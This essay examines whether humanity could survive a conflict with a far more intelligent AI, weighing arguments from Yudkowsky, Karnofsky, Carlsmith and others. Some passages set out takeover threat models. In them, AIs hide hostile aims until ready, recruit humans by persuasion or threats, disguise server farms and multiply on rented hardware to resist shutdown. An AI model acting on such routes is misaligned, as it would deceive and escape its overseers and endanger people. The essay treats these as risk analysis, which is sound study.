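# Could humans survive a conflict with a far more intelligent AI, and how should the odds be judged?

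## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether humanity could survive a conflict with a far more capable AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the view that it could not, wrote in TIME in 2023 that the likely result of facing an opposed superhuman intelligence is "a total loss". He compared the contest to a child playing against a chess program and to the 11th century fighting the 21st.

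One intuition is that the smarter side would win, because it foresees more and makes fewer mistakes. Another is that the side with the armies and power stations would win, because a plan achieves little without somebody or something to carry it out. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a newsletter's review of a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, relies partly on the second intuition: a rogue AI would begin with a "massive material disadvantage" against governments and large companies. The two intuitions favor the same side in most human contests, because the smarter side also tends to be better equipped, but here the AI would start with more intelligence and humans with more equipment.

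### Splitting the risk

The probability that AI wipes out humanity in such a conflict is the product of three others:

- the probability that a large capability gap between AI and humanity ever arises;
- the probability that, given such a gap, the system's aims conflict with human survival;
- the probability that, given both the gap and the conflict, humans do not survive.

If G is the gap, C the conflict and S human survival, the risk is P(G) × P(C | G) × P(not S | G and C). This holds even if the three events are not independent, because each factor is conditional on the earlier ones. P(S | G and C) is the conditional survival odds, and Yudkowsky's "total loss" is a claim only about those odds.

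A person's overall estimate of the risk is, by itself, almost no guide to how they think a conflict would go. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that someone puts the gap at 30%, conflict given the gap at 10%, and extinction given both at 95%. The product is 0.30 × 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.0285, a little under 3%. This person thinks a fight would be nearly hopeless but is 97% confident that humanity will not end this way. A second person, who answers 90%, 60% and 10%, is far more hopeful about a fight but arrives at 5.4%, nearly twice the overall risk.

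Published versions of the argument often divide it differently. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) use two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. They then sort the futures in which humanity survives by which premise fails. However, the second premise combines hostility and defeat, and "powerful" covers weapons and influence as well as intelligence. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) uses six premises. He multiplied their probabilities to get about 5% by 2070, and later raised the estimate to more than 10%. His fifth premise, that misaligned power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone, comes closest to the last factor above, but it does not assume a large gap in intelligence. Carlsmith requires only systems that beat the best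 humans at some set of tasks that confer power, such as research, hacking or military strategy, and that plan with an understanding of what power would do for them. His probability for that premise therefore cannot be used as the conditional odds of survival.

Carlsmith also warns that people find it hard to imagine what they would believe if the earlier premises were true. This is especially hard here because the outbreak of a conflict would itself be evidence about who would win. A system that plans well and expects to lose has a reason to wait. Carlsmith notes that it might behave well long after its release, for as long as seeking power openly was not worth the risk of detection. If a system that plans well did attack, it would presumably expect a good chance of winning. Conflicts could also start in other ways. Kaj Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios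 of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, points out that an AI that turns on its makers may want only room to act and protection against rival AIs, rather than control of the world. Or humans might discover the system's aims early and strike first. The odds differ between these cases, perhaps by a lot, and a single estimate averages over them.

### Extinction, disempowerment and costly victory

"Losing" to an AI can mean several things. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses *extinction* literally, to mean that no living members of *Homo sapiens* remain. A catastrophe that killed billions but left survivors would not count. The paper distinguishes extinction from *irreversible collapse*, in which people live on but can never rebuild an adequate civilisation, and from *disempowerment*, in which humans permanently lose the ability to decide their future, whether they die out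 or remain numerous and even prosperous.

At the other end, humans win but suffer terrible losses. Sotala's example is an AI that acts too early, on a plan that kills hundreds of millions of people but fails to take over the world.

| Outcome of the conflict | Are humans alive? | Do they decide their own future? | Have they won? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victory at small cost | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Costly victory | Yes, perhaps after hundreds of millions of deaths | Yes | Yes |
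| Stand-off or shared power | Yes | In part | No |
| Disempowerment with survivors | Yes | No, permanently | No |
| Extinction | No | No | No |

Writers often treat these rows as interchangeable. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reports that both people who warn of the danger and people who dismiss it use "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" risk as near-synonyms. To avoid this confusion, the paper uses "existential risk" to mean primarily the risk of extinction. Yet its reconstruction of the standard argument about superintelligence ends with disempowerment, in which humans would find it virtually impossible to regain control. An argument for extinction also needs a reason why the system would kill everybody and a way for it to reach them all.

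Sienicki and Sienicki emphasize this missing step. Human populations are dispersed, they depend on infrastructure to different degrees, and some could adapt after modern institutions had gone. Explaining how AI brings down those institutions therefore does not explain how the last survivors die. The objection is sound, but it shows only that an argument for human defeat does not establish extinction. A system with permanent control would have plenty of time to kill any survivors if it had a motive.

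"Survive" thus asks less than "win". If every human victory leaves humans alive, then

P(survive) = P(win) + P(survive without winning).

An argument that humans could never outplay a superior opponent lowers the first term towards zero but doesn't change the second. Carlsmith describes one way the second could be above zero. A system makes so many copies of itself that humans cannot remove them without shutting down the internet or destroying the world's computers, and the two sides settle into some division of power. He calls this situation dire and doubts that it would be stable, since systems with long-term goals would still have the incentive and the opportunity to gain more power.

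The odds of survival depend on whether we mean survival for a year after the conflict begins, for a century, or forever. In a reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues consider thousands of years, and they think even ordinary nation-states pose a serious risk of extinction-level catastrophe over that period. They also doubt that humanity could deter AIs vastly more powerful than itself. Someone considering only the first decade of a stand-off may be much more hopeful without disagreeing with them about any facts.

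### Capability gap and starting position

A *superintelligence* is a system that far surpasses the best humans and human organisations at nearly all mental work. This excludes chess programs, which are far better than people at only one thing, and systems that can outperform any single scientist but not a large laboratory.

The *capability gap* is the difference between two parties in how well they predict events and choose actions that achieve their aims. The comparison has to assume that both have the same money, tools and information. If capability included resources such as tanks and money, "the more capable side wins" would be true by definition and therefore useless. Carlsmith avoids this problem by defining "more intelligent" as better at planning, learning, communicating, deducing and similar tasks, and he explicitly excludes broader notions such as success at achieving objectives.

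A side's *starting position* is the people, weapons, energy, money, access and information it holds when the conflict begins. Humans hold most of the physical items, and they also "get to make the first move", as the publisher's description of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* puts it. They build the system and decide what to connect it to. But Carlsmith lists some possible advantages for an AI in a militarised conflict: it may have no "return address" for a retaliatory strike, it may survive conditions that would kill people, and it may be able to keep back-up copies of itself. He also notes an advantage for humans, which is that the world's infrastructure suits human use.

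The starting position also changes. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that operators may widen a system's role over time, and that some deployments could allow a system to obtain more resources for itself. The same system would therefore enter a conflict from a very different position after ten years of running ports and electricity grids than on its first day in a closed laboratory. An adversary that can choose when the conflict starts has some influence over what both sides hold at that point.

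Sienicki and Sienicki express a party's effective power as a function of several things, including cognitive capability, autonomy, resources, delegated authority and coordination. They rightly leave the function unspecified, because nobody knows it. Much of the dispute about survival is about how far a given advantage in capability can make up for a weaker starting position. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (x-risk is short for existential risk), Katja Grace (2022) separates two claims that people often merge. The first, which may be true, is that a party with more overall control tends to gain still more. The second is that a party with more intelligence tends to gain control even when its rival begins with more of everything else. The case for certain defeat depends on the second claim, and Grace knew of no reason to believe it as a general rule.

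A party has what Bostrom calls a *decisive strategic advantage* when its lead is large enough to allow complete world domination. *Decisive strategic advantage*, a reference entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, adds that the advantage depends on circumstances, since a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. According to the entry, dominating the world may also be much harder than destroying it. Because a system that could never rule the world might still be able to wreck it, Sotala introduces a lower threshold, a "major strategic advantage", for anything that can pose a catastrophic risk to human society. A system that could rule the world might also leave its inhabitants alive, so proof that an AI would or would not reach a decisive strategic advantage would not settle whether people survive.

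### How large is a large gap?

The phrase "far more intelligent" covers a wide range, from a system slightly better than the best human at most tasks, through one that outdoes any company or government agency, to one that outdoes all of humanity working together. In Grace's two examples, the world's AI systems probably could not take over if their total capability were slightly greater than the mathematician John von Neumann's, but probably could if it matched that of a million present-day civilisations.

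She argues against treating the bottom of the range like the top because human power comes mostly from societies and their accumulated knowledge, and only a little from individual brilliance. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with von Neumann working on it. By the same reasoning, a system somewhat smarter than one person should not be able to design better weapons than a hundred thousand people can.

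In a note, Grace gives an exception to this reasoning for tasks where people's abilities do not add up. If the best mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty nine but not ten, a thousand of them together still cannot solve a ten. The first system that can solve one has surpassed all of humanity at this task by being only slightly better than the best mathematician. It is an open question how much of a conflict would resemble the difficulty-ten problem and how much would resemble the bomb project. Software can also be copied. With enough hardware, a program that matches one excellent engineer could run as a million of them, so a small difference in ability per mind can accompany a large difference in total ability.

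An argument can therefore be good at only one end of the range. The fact that large organisations achieve what no genius can is a reason to doubt that a single system at the bottom would win, but it doesn't apply to one that outthinks every organisation combined. The claim that an AI would anticipate any countermeasure is plausible at the top, but false of a system only a little cleverer than its opponents. People often argue that AI will soon pass the best humans, which concerns the bottom of the range, and then describe a conflict with an opponent from the top. The reviewer in Understanding AI objects to this step, expecting the first superhuman system to be only slightly ahead and to have close rivals within months, so that the best AI would face humans advised by the second-best. If this forecast is right, a large gap is less likely, but the odds of surviving one are unchanged.

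An AI could be dangerous before it reaches superintelligence. Sotala's chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* covers capabilities that could lead to catastrophe and might emerge anywhere between narrow AI and full superintelligence.

### Evidence without a direct test

A direct test of the odds that humans would survive such a conflict, if one occurred, would need a real conflict, a large gap in intelligence and a recorded outcome, preferably in many cases. Nobody has such a case, and the available evidence has only some of these elements.

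Theoretical arguments directly address a large gap in intelligence, but their conclusions depend on assumptions about what intelligence can do. Wars between unequal societies, and the fate of species that met humans, are real conflicts with known outcomes, though the stronger side in a war usually had better equipment but was rarely more intelligent. Games with a handicap are the closest to an experiment, because researchers can measure the gap in skill and set the starting position exactly. Unlike real conflicts, however, board games have fixed rules and both players can see the whole board.

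Tests of present AI systems measure the right kind of opponent, but not one far more intelligent than humans. Sienicki and Sienicki add that a test score is evidence about a capability, and becomes evidence about catastrophe only when combined with an account of how that capability would lead to harm. Scenario studies try to provide such accounts, but they are more informative about whether a route to extinction exists than about how likely extinction is. Experts do give numerical estimates of the likelihood, but they have no observed conflicts with a superintelligence to base them on.

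## The argument that a far more capable opponent wins

Yudkowsky and Soares gave chapter 6 of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the title *We'd Lose*. The reasoning behind it goes back to essays that Yudkowsky wrote in 2008. In outline:

1. People can predict that a far more skilled agent will get what it wants, even when they cannot predict how.
2. If the gap in skill is large enough, the weaker side cannot find mistakes in the stronger side's choices. Whatever flaw the weaker side sees, its opponent has seen too.
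3. The stronger side can also use options that the weaker side does not know exist.
4. These advantages are large enough to make up for everything humans hold when the conflict begins.
5. Therefore humans lose a conflict with a superintelligence.

Premises 1 to 3 are about how well each side chooses. The conclusion does not follow without premise 4, which is about how much good choices help against people, weapons and power stations.

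### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky asks what it means to believe that Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, is a better player than another grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky plays too weakly to tell the two apart by their moves. He would guess the same next move for either man, whichever looked best to him. But a game could still test his belief, because he thinks Kasparov is more likely to win.

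His other example is a friend who drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He cannot predict whether the friend will turn left or right at any junction, but he is confident enough that they will reach the airport to get into the car. He only needs to know that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get him there and knows the city.

A reader objected that a pinball is just as predictable, though no intelligence guides it. Nobody can calculate its path, but gravity reliably brings it to the hole. Another reader gave a good answer. If you know the chance of each bounce, you can work out where the ball ends up. But the chances you would give to each of Kasparov's moves do not tell you that he will win unless you also know that he is trying to.

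*Vingean uncertainty*, a later article, develops this answer with a thought experiment about Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue has 20 legal moves, and an observer can do no better than give each a 5% chance. A second machine, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using the observer's percentages. The observer's forecast for the next move is the same for both machines on every turn, yet the observer expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. Deep Blue plays an unexpected move only if it has rated that move above all the others, so the move is probably better than it looks, whereas an unexpected move from RandomBlue is probably a bad one picked by chance.

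The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge found that he could not write a story about a character far more intelligent than himself. *Vinge's Principle*, an article named after him on the reference site Arbital, explains that anyone who could predict Deep Blue's exact moves could play chess at least as well by copying them. So as a chess program gets stronger, an observer becomes less sure of its next move but more sure that it will win.

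This refutes the common reply that nobody should expect an AI to win unless they can describe how, but it gives no positive reason to expect a win. Yudkowsky (2015) points out in *Cognitive uncontainability* that a system can be less competent than humans overall and still surprise them, because it searches among options that humans handle badly. Unpredictability alone is therefore not evidence of strength.

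### Relative efficiency

Premise 2 comes from *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, part of the book's online supplement. Alice is *efficient relative to Bob* in a domain when Bob cannot predict any of the ways she errs there. She may still make large errors.

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the idea with the stock market. Your uncle likes the *Super Mario Bros.* games, so he buys Nintendo shares at $14.81 and expects to get rich. But the people who sold him the shares also know about the games. If nobody in finance did, and the shares cost a dollar, the first hedge fund to find out would buy them until the price rose. Anyone who trades on a piece of knowledge moves the price, which removes the profit to be made from it. Tomorrow's price may be far from today's, but your uncle can't tell whether it will be higher or lower.

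They extend the idea to visiting aliens with millennia more science than ours, who estimate the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun. Their estimate will be wrong. But it would be silly to expect it to be 10% too low on the grounds that they forgot how light hydrogen is, because if we can think of that, so can they. In symbols, if Alice's estimate of a quantity x is a, then Bob's own best guess after hearing her estimate is also a:

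E_Bob[x | a] = a

The equivalent condition for decisions is that once Bob knows what Alice has chosen, he cannot name an alternative that he should expect to serve her goals better. A sensible amateur treats Magnus Carlsen, another former world champion, this way. If Carlsen makes a move that looks bad, the amateur assumes he himself has missed something and studies the board to find it.

Yudkowsky and Soares say this requires a large gap in ability. You will usually lose to a moderately better player, but you will sometimes correctly spot a blunder. Efficiency also depends on what help the weaker side has. Carlsen is efficient relative to most humans but not relative to the chess program Stockfish, so an amateur who consults Stockfish can point out his mistakes. Humans with trustworthy AI advisers might likewise spot the mistakes of a superintelligence only slightly more capable than those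 advisers.

An AI that is efficient relative to humans will already have considered that humans might cut the power to its data center. If it has a plan under which the power cut comes too late or makes no difference, it will use that plan. Films encourage people to expect worse planning from an AI. In *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, a supposedly brilliant AI tries to wipe out life on Earth by lifting a city into the sky and dropping it. In December 2024, Yudkowsky and Soares asked GPT-4o, then an OpenAI chatbot, whether Ultron had better methods available, and it listed several, including an engineered virus. If a 2024 chatbot could see the flaw in Ultron's plan, a superintelligence would too.

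However, a party can see a flaw in its plan and still have no better plan. A chess player with only a king against a king and queen may know exactly how he will lose. Relative efficiency means that the AI will not lose through a mistake that humans could have pointed out, but it could still lose because none of its options was good enough. Humans also do not always have to surprise the AI, since some defenses work even against an opponent who expects them.

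People sometimes beat the market, which also makes it a less reassuring model for an attacker. The supplement mentions friends of Yudkowsky and Soares who profited by foreseeing how the COVID lockdowns would affect share prices. Another part of it, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, notes that Warren Buffett made $12 billion in six years by buying into Bank of America after the financial crisis. Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that you cannot beat the market in most stocks most of the time. That is enough to make your uncle's plan to beat it a bad one, but for an AI secretly preparing an attack, a single mistake that somebody notices could be fatal.

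### Options the weaker side does not know exist

Some strategies are impossible to recognise even when you see them. Yudkowsky imagines people in the 11th century who want to cool a house. They would understand a plan to run river water over nearby surfaces, but they would not recognise an unexplained drawing of an air conditioner as a better solution, because they would not know the facts that make it work. He argues that a superintelligence might have options against us that we could not recognise either. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of the book, reports a military version of the argument, in which a cavalry regiment of 1825 faces a modern army. It also gives the book's other reasons for expecting defeat, including that machines could think thousands of times faster than people and copy themselves in minutes.

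Premise 3 shows that people overlook attacks they can't imagine when they judge their chances, as they often do, by imagining ways an AI might attack and thinking of a defense against each. It doesn't show that a decisive unknown attack exists, or that an AI could find it in time. The 21st century has air conditioners because of long experiment and industry as well as thought. Some facts also can't be predicted by any amount of thought, and AI Impacts, a research group, argues that chaos theory puts provable limits on some forecasts.

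In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom listed "cognitive superpowers" that would matter in a takeover. Holden Karnofsky summarises them in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. The table shows what each could give an AI that starts with little except its intelligence.

| Ability | What the AI could gain |
|---|---|
| Research on AI itself | A more capable successor, and so a wider gap |
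| Hacking | Access to computers and to the equipment they control |
| Manipulating people | Humans who act on its behalf |
| Making money | Hardware, property and services |
| Strategy | Better plans, and no attempt that humans could detect and stop |
| Weapons research | Arms that are quick and cheap to build but could overpower armies |

Each ability lets the AI use thought to get something it lacks at the start, as premise 4 requires. An AI might not need all six. If the first worked well enough, the AI could use it to gain the others, and an AI that could earn money and win people over could pay them to do what it could not do itself. But we can't tell from the list how much an AI could gain from each ability before humans noticed and resisted.

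*Intelligence as Privilege Escalation*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, gives a reason to think an AI might gain power slowly. Its author distinguishes intelligence from "keyholder" power, which people hold because the world contains locks that open for them. A billionaire, for example, can move a fortune because banks accept his signature. Much of the power humanity would start with is keyholder power, including command of armies and ownership of data centers. The author describes intelligence as the ability to get through locks without the key, as a hacker does. He or she thinks a sufficiently superior mind could seize vast power in one leap, but cannot think of any individual who has done anything so drastic since humans invented keyholder arrangements. However, all those individuals had human intelligence, so their record may be weak evidence of how well the locks would hold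 against something far more intelligent.

### Many copies of an ordinary mind

Karnofsky also argues that AIs could defeat humanity without being much more intelligent than people. He supposes that around 2036 somebody builds a system that can do whatever a human can do when working remotely from a computer. Training such a system takes far more computation than running it, so the computing power used for training could afterwards run a great many copies. He adapts his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra: 10³⁰ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train the system, and 10¹⁴ per second to run one copy. Then

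10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ per second = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years.

The computation that trained one system could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky says this is more than a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google, more than a hundred times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. These inputs are forecasts, and the number of copies changes in proportion to them. If each copy needed ten times as much computation to run, there would be 30 million, still more than ten times the personnel of the US armed forces. Karnofsky says that the report's central estimates would give even more copies, but later.

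This argument does not need premises 2 and 3. Copies with human abilities would make mistakes that humans could spot, and they would know of no options beyond human understanding. Their advantage would be their number, but they would start outnumbered, with 300 million copies facing about five billion people of working age. Karnofsky expects them to reach billions by earning money to rent more hardware and by finding ways to run more copies on the hardware they have.

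Karnofsky agrees that switching off the servers would make things harder for the AIs, but he doubts that it would stop them. They would need somewhere safe to operate, and he suggests they could recruit human allies, by persuasion or threats, to buy property and rent servers under the allies' names. They could also falsify what a company sees, so that its server farm appears to be doing profitable work while serving as their headquarters. Until they were ready, they would mostly behave well, just as people planning a revolution avoid isolated, hopeless attacks. He also argues that limiting the number of copies would not remove the danger, because a single AI that found enough security holes could start to multiply on rented machines.

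Karnofsky argues that the outcome depends on "the total number and resources of AIs vs. humans". He accepts the intuition that the better-equipped side wins, and predicts that the AIs would become that side. Someone can disagree with him without arguing about the limits of intelligence. They can doubt that the AIs would gain such an advantage before humans acted, or that systems controlled by rival companies and governments would all work together. Karnofsky assumes this cooperation as part of the scenario, and his argument depends heavily on it. If half the copies defended humans, the numbers would no longer favor the attackers.

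### Is the conclusion true by definition?

Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as predicting and steering the world. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review of their book in the magazine Reason, objects that this assumes the conclusion. If steering means making the world go where you want, then the more intelligent party gets its way by definition. The reviewer distinguishes understanding from action. An economist can understand a market without directing it, and Google Maps can predict a traffic jam without being able to clear it.

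Some people who expect defeat do make this circular argument. *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent*, another LessWrong essay, defines intelligence as whatever lets you choose what happens despite active opposition. By that definition, building something more intelligent than all humans means giving up control to it, with "no extra argument steps necessary". The logic is valid, but nobody could then know that a system was more intelligent than humanity until it had won.

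Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, applies a similar definition to people. If intelligence is the ability to achieve your goals across many domains, he writes, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. If it is skill with abstract concepts, then the most powerful people are not the most intelligent. Patel thinks power comes mainly from the authority and trust that get large numbers of people to cooperate with you.

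Yudkowsky and Soares reply that they do not mind which word people use, because they mean a kind of work that can be measured. Prediction is the easier case. Suppose a forecaster gives rain a probability p and scores ln p if it rains and ln(1 − p) if it does not. If it rains on a fraction q of such days, the average score is

q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p),

which is highest when p = q. Honest and accurate forecasts earn the best score, so we can compare two minds at prediction without making them fight. Steering is harder to measure because minds can have different goals, but once the goal is fixed we can observe how reliably each reaches it. Stockfish steers chessboards towards checkmate better than any human does.

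This answers the objection for prediction. An agent's success at steering also depends on its means. *Disentangling Competence and Intelligence* gives the example of an agent that loses its legs and can then achieve far fewer goals, though it would be odd to call it less intelligent. The capability gap is already defined by comparing parties with the same means, so it accounts for this. With that definition the argument is no longer circular, but premise 4 needs its own evidence.

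Reason's reviewer also points out that markets both predict and steer, and have made people richer instead of killing them. This casts doubt on the idea that every capable system is hostile, but it doesn't help predict who would win if one were. Patel's contrast between physicists and politicians is weaker when applied to a superintelligence, which would by definition be better than humans at politics too. He accepts that a digital mind could have a politician's skills. But his point about authority still holds. A president's orders work because millions of people regard the government as legitimate, and an AI would not gain that legitimacy by being clever.

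Patel's own example of intelligence leading to power involves groups. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, but a country with many Trevithicks set up a global empire. One reader replied that an AI could run as thousands of near-identical copies with shared goals. The right comparison would then be with the country, which brings the argument back to Karnofsky's.

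### What a chess record proves

We are confident that Kasparov would beat Mr. G because, as a commenter under *Belief in Intelligence* notes, Kasparov's record shows that he can defeat all ordinary masters. That record consists of thousands of games, but no superintelligence has a record against humanity.

We may not need a track record to judge how capable someone is. In Yudkowsky's airport example, the passenger may never have seen the friend drive this route, and relies on the friend's general competence. *Vingean uncertainty* gives the example of a giant alien machine with superconducting cables, from which we could infer that its builders were extremely intelligent without having watched them compete at anything. The question here also assumes that the AI is more capable, so nobody has to prove it with a track record.

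These answers deal with only half of what we learn from the games. Kasparov's record shows both that he is the better player and that skill decides chess games. Assuming a large gap in ability gives us the first fact about an AI, but doesn't establish that skill would decide a war. The airport passenger knows both that the driver is competent and that competent drivers usually reach airports. Nobody knows how far a war between an AI and humanity would depend on skill rather than equipment or luck.

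### Can the position be won?

Some games cannot be won by skill. In tic-tac-toe, Yudkowsky's example, even a perfect player can only draw against a human who knows the basic strategies. The airport example also depends on the roads being open and the flight not leaving in five minutes. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that greater skill can make up for having fewer pieces in chess. Carlsen would probably still beat you after giving up a rook, and the more he outclasses you, the more pieces he has to give up to make the game roughly even. A large enough handicap can therefore cancel an advantage in skill, at least in chess.

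Their side's best reply is that the world offers far more options than a board game. In Yudkowsky's example, tic-tac-toe limits the machine only as long as it cannot turn its own circuits into a radio, reach the internet and offer a bystander $20,000 to punch the human player. *Vingean uncertainty* makes a similar exception only for domains that are extremely simple and sufficiently closed, and the world is neither. This is a good answer to the tic-tac-toe comparison, because having more options makes it more likely that one of them wins.

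But an open world gives the weaker side more options too. Yudkowsky and Soares write that Stockfish wins no matter how the human struggles, "short of turning Stockfish off". A person with no chance of beating Stockfish at chess can still stop it by unplugging the computer it runs on. A superintelligence, unlike Stockfish, would know that people could unplug it, but it would still have to find a way to prevent that.

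Kraus thinks companies could make a takeover harder by guarding their models better and using other AI systems to watch for signs of malice, and laboratories could make it harder to start a pandemic. By the time a superintelligence exists, billions of capable AI agents might stand in its way. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that humans would not know how to steer those agents well enough to keep them on our side. Kraus replies that imperfect steering might be enough to prevent widespread collusion among them. The odds of surviving a conflict therefore depend partly on how well humans have learned to control AI in general.

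A simple gambling model shows how much the form of the conflict matters. According to *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent*, an AI needs only to be slightly but consistently better than us. The essay's example is the team video game *Dota 2*, in which a player whose rating is 1,500 points higher gives an otherwise even team about a 75% chance of winning. (The essay then reaches odds of 6,561 to 1 by multiplying eight such steps together, which is no longer a slight advantage.) Suppose that an AI wins each contest against humans with probability 75%, and that it starts with 1 of the 1,024 units of everything that matters. If each contest is for a single unit and they continue until one side has nothing, the standard formula for such a gamble gives the AI a chance of

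(1 − 1/3) / (1 − (1/3)¹⁰²⁴) ≈ 67%.

If the AI starts with five units instead of one, its chance of winning is above 99%. If it starts with one unit but humans can force it to stake everything it has in each contest, it must double its holdings ten times in a row. Its chance is then 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%, down from two in three with no change in its skill or starting position. The model favors the AI in one respect, because it assumes that having more units does not help a side win a contest. Whether Premise 4 is true of an AI could therefore depend on whether the AI gains ground for years in steps too small to provoke a full response or is caught in the first week.

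## Limits on what intelligence can achieve

The argument that humans would certainly lose assumes that an AI could make up for a lack of people, weapons and power stations by making good enough choices. Several writers doubt this because they think extra intelligence often achieves little. Some plans depend on events that nobody can foresee, or on experiments that take time. People already do some tasks about as well as anyone could, and some situations may be hopeless whatever choices are made.

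### Chaos and the forecast horizon

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and so could see the future as clearly as the past. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) answers him with chaos theory. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. No measurement is perfectly precise, so even an intellect that understood the laws perfectly could make useful forecasts of such a system only for a limited time.

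Suppose a forecaster's initial error is δ. After a time t it has grown to δe^(λt), where λ (the Lyapunov exponent) is the rate of growth. The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches ε, the largest the forecaster can tolerate. Setting δe^(λT) = ε and solving for T gives the forecast horizon:

T = (1/λ) · ln(ε/δ)

The error doubles every (ln 2)/λ. If the forecaster measures a thousand times more precisely, T grows by (ln 1000)/λ, which is log₂ 1000 ≈ 10 doubling times. Another thousandfold improvement adds only another ten doubling times and is probably much harder to achieve.

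*How Far Can We Trust Chaos?* (Angelidis, Makris and colleagues, 2025) studies a simple chaotic system in which each number x is followed by 4x(1 − x). Every extra decimal digit of precision extends the forecast by about 3.3 steps. An exact formula gives the thousandth number without calculating the 999 before it, but it doesn't extend the forecast, because any rounding error in the starting value still doubles with each step.

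Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, works through a physical example. A ball bounces between three disks, each 2 cm in radius and at least 5 cm apart. The uncertainty about its position grows at least fivefold with each bounce. If it starts at the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ meters, then after 12 bounces it is

5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ m ≈ 2.4 cm,

which is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody can say whether the ball will hit the next one. A player who could place the ball only to within a tenth of a millimeter would be equally lost after three or four bounces. A millionfold gain in precision therefore buys fewer than nine bounces, and quantum mechanics prevents the player from going much further.

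Weather is the standard example, but how far ahead it can be predicted is disputed. Heninger and Johnson say that simulations become useless after about 10 days, when they do worse than historical averages. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) describes a stricter possibility, in which a fluid can't be predicted beyond a fixed time, no matter how small the initial uncertainty is. That could happen if smaller errors grew faster, so that each improvement in measurement extended the forecast by less than the one before.

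Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenge the usual limit of about two weeks on weather forecasting. They adjusted the starting conditions of 2020 forecasts made with GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model. The average error at ten days fell by 86%, and some skill lasted beyond 30 days. However, they made the adjustments by comparing each forecast with the weather that followed, so their result shows that such starting conditions exist, but not that anyone could find them in advance. When they gave the same conditions to another model, the error fell by at most 21%, so part of the gain probably came from correcting GraphCast's own faults. AI weather models may also make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports that four recent models had difficulty reproducing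 the rapid early growth of very small errors.

Chaos matters more to a conflict if people are chaotic too. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) estimates that 1/λ for chaos in neurons is typically less than a second. By the formula above, a brain scan a thousand times more precise would extend a forecast of that activity by less than seven seconds. This rules out some of the more extravagant stories about superintelligence, because no intelligence could foresee the chains of events they depend on. In one, an AI says something that makes its user speak to the next person in a slightly different tone, which eventually leads to factories building weapons against humanity.

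But people are predictable in many ways. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) accepts that some human behavior can be predicted long in advance. A swindler can fool a victim without being able to predict what the victim's neurons will do.

### Control without prediction

The best reply to the chaos argument is that an agent can often control what it cannot predict. Heninger notes that professional pinball players avoid the chaotic parts of the table. They catch the ball on a flipper, then send it up a ramp that scores well and returns it to them. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball* adds the example of fusion reactors, where fast control systems keep correcting the hot, extremely chaotic plasma before it can escape.

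This works because, by the horizon formula, errors grow only by a factor of e^(λΔ) between corrections made at intervals of length Δ. On Heninger's table, if a player could nudge the ball after every bounce, the error would grow only fivefold between nudges, instead of 240-million-fold over 12 bounces.

*Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence*, an essay replying to Heninger's work, objects that if chaos made ambitious plans impossible, humans could not carry them out either, yet they do. Chaos would protect humanity only if we had already found nearly all the regularities in the world, leaving little for a superintelligence to discover. This would be very hard to show, especially for anyone who also expects human science to keep advancing.

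However, controlling a system requires continued access to it. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, one reader points out that opponents who observe and react faster can cancel a small nudge, even if they are much less intelligent, and another says that a chaotic system stops doing what you wanted once you lose contact with it. Chaos is therefore a serious obstacle to an AI that has to start a long plan from a closed laboratory and then leave it alone, but much less of one to an AI that already runs the ports and electricity grids and can correct its plan every minute.

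### Experiments, materials and time

Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* (2008) is about how much a mind could learn from very little data. Its characters are highly intelligent humans who discover that they live inside a simulation. They think far faster than the beings outside, and they work out a great deal about the outer world from a trickle of images. Yudkowsky compares them to a superintelligence watching through a webcam. He claims that it would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple.

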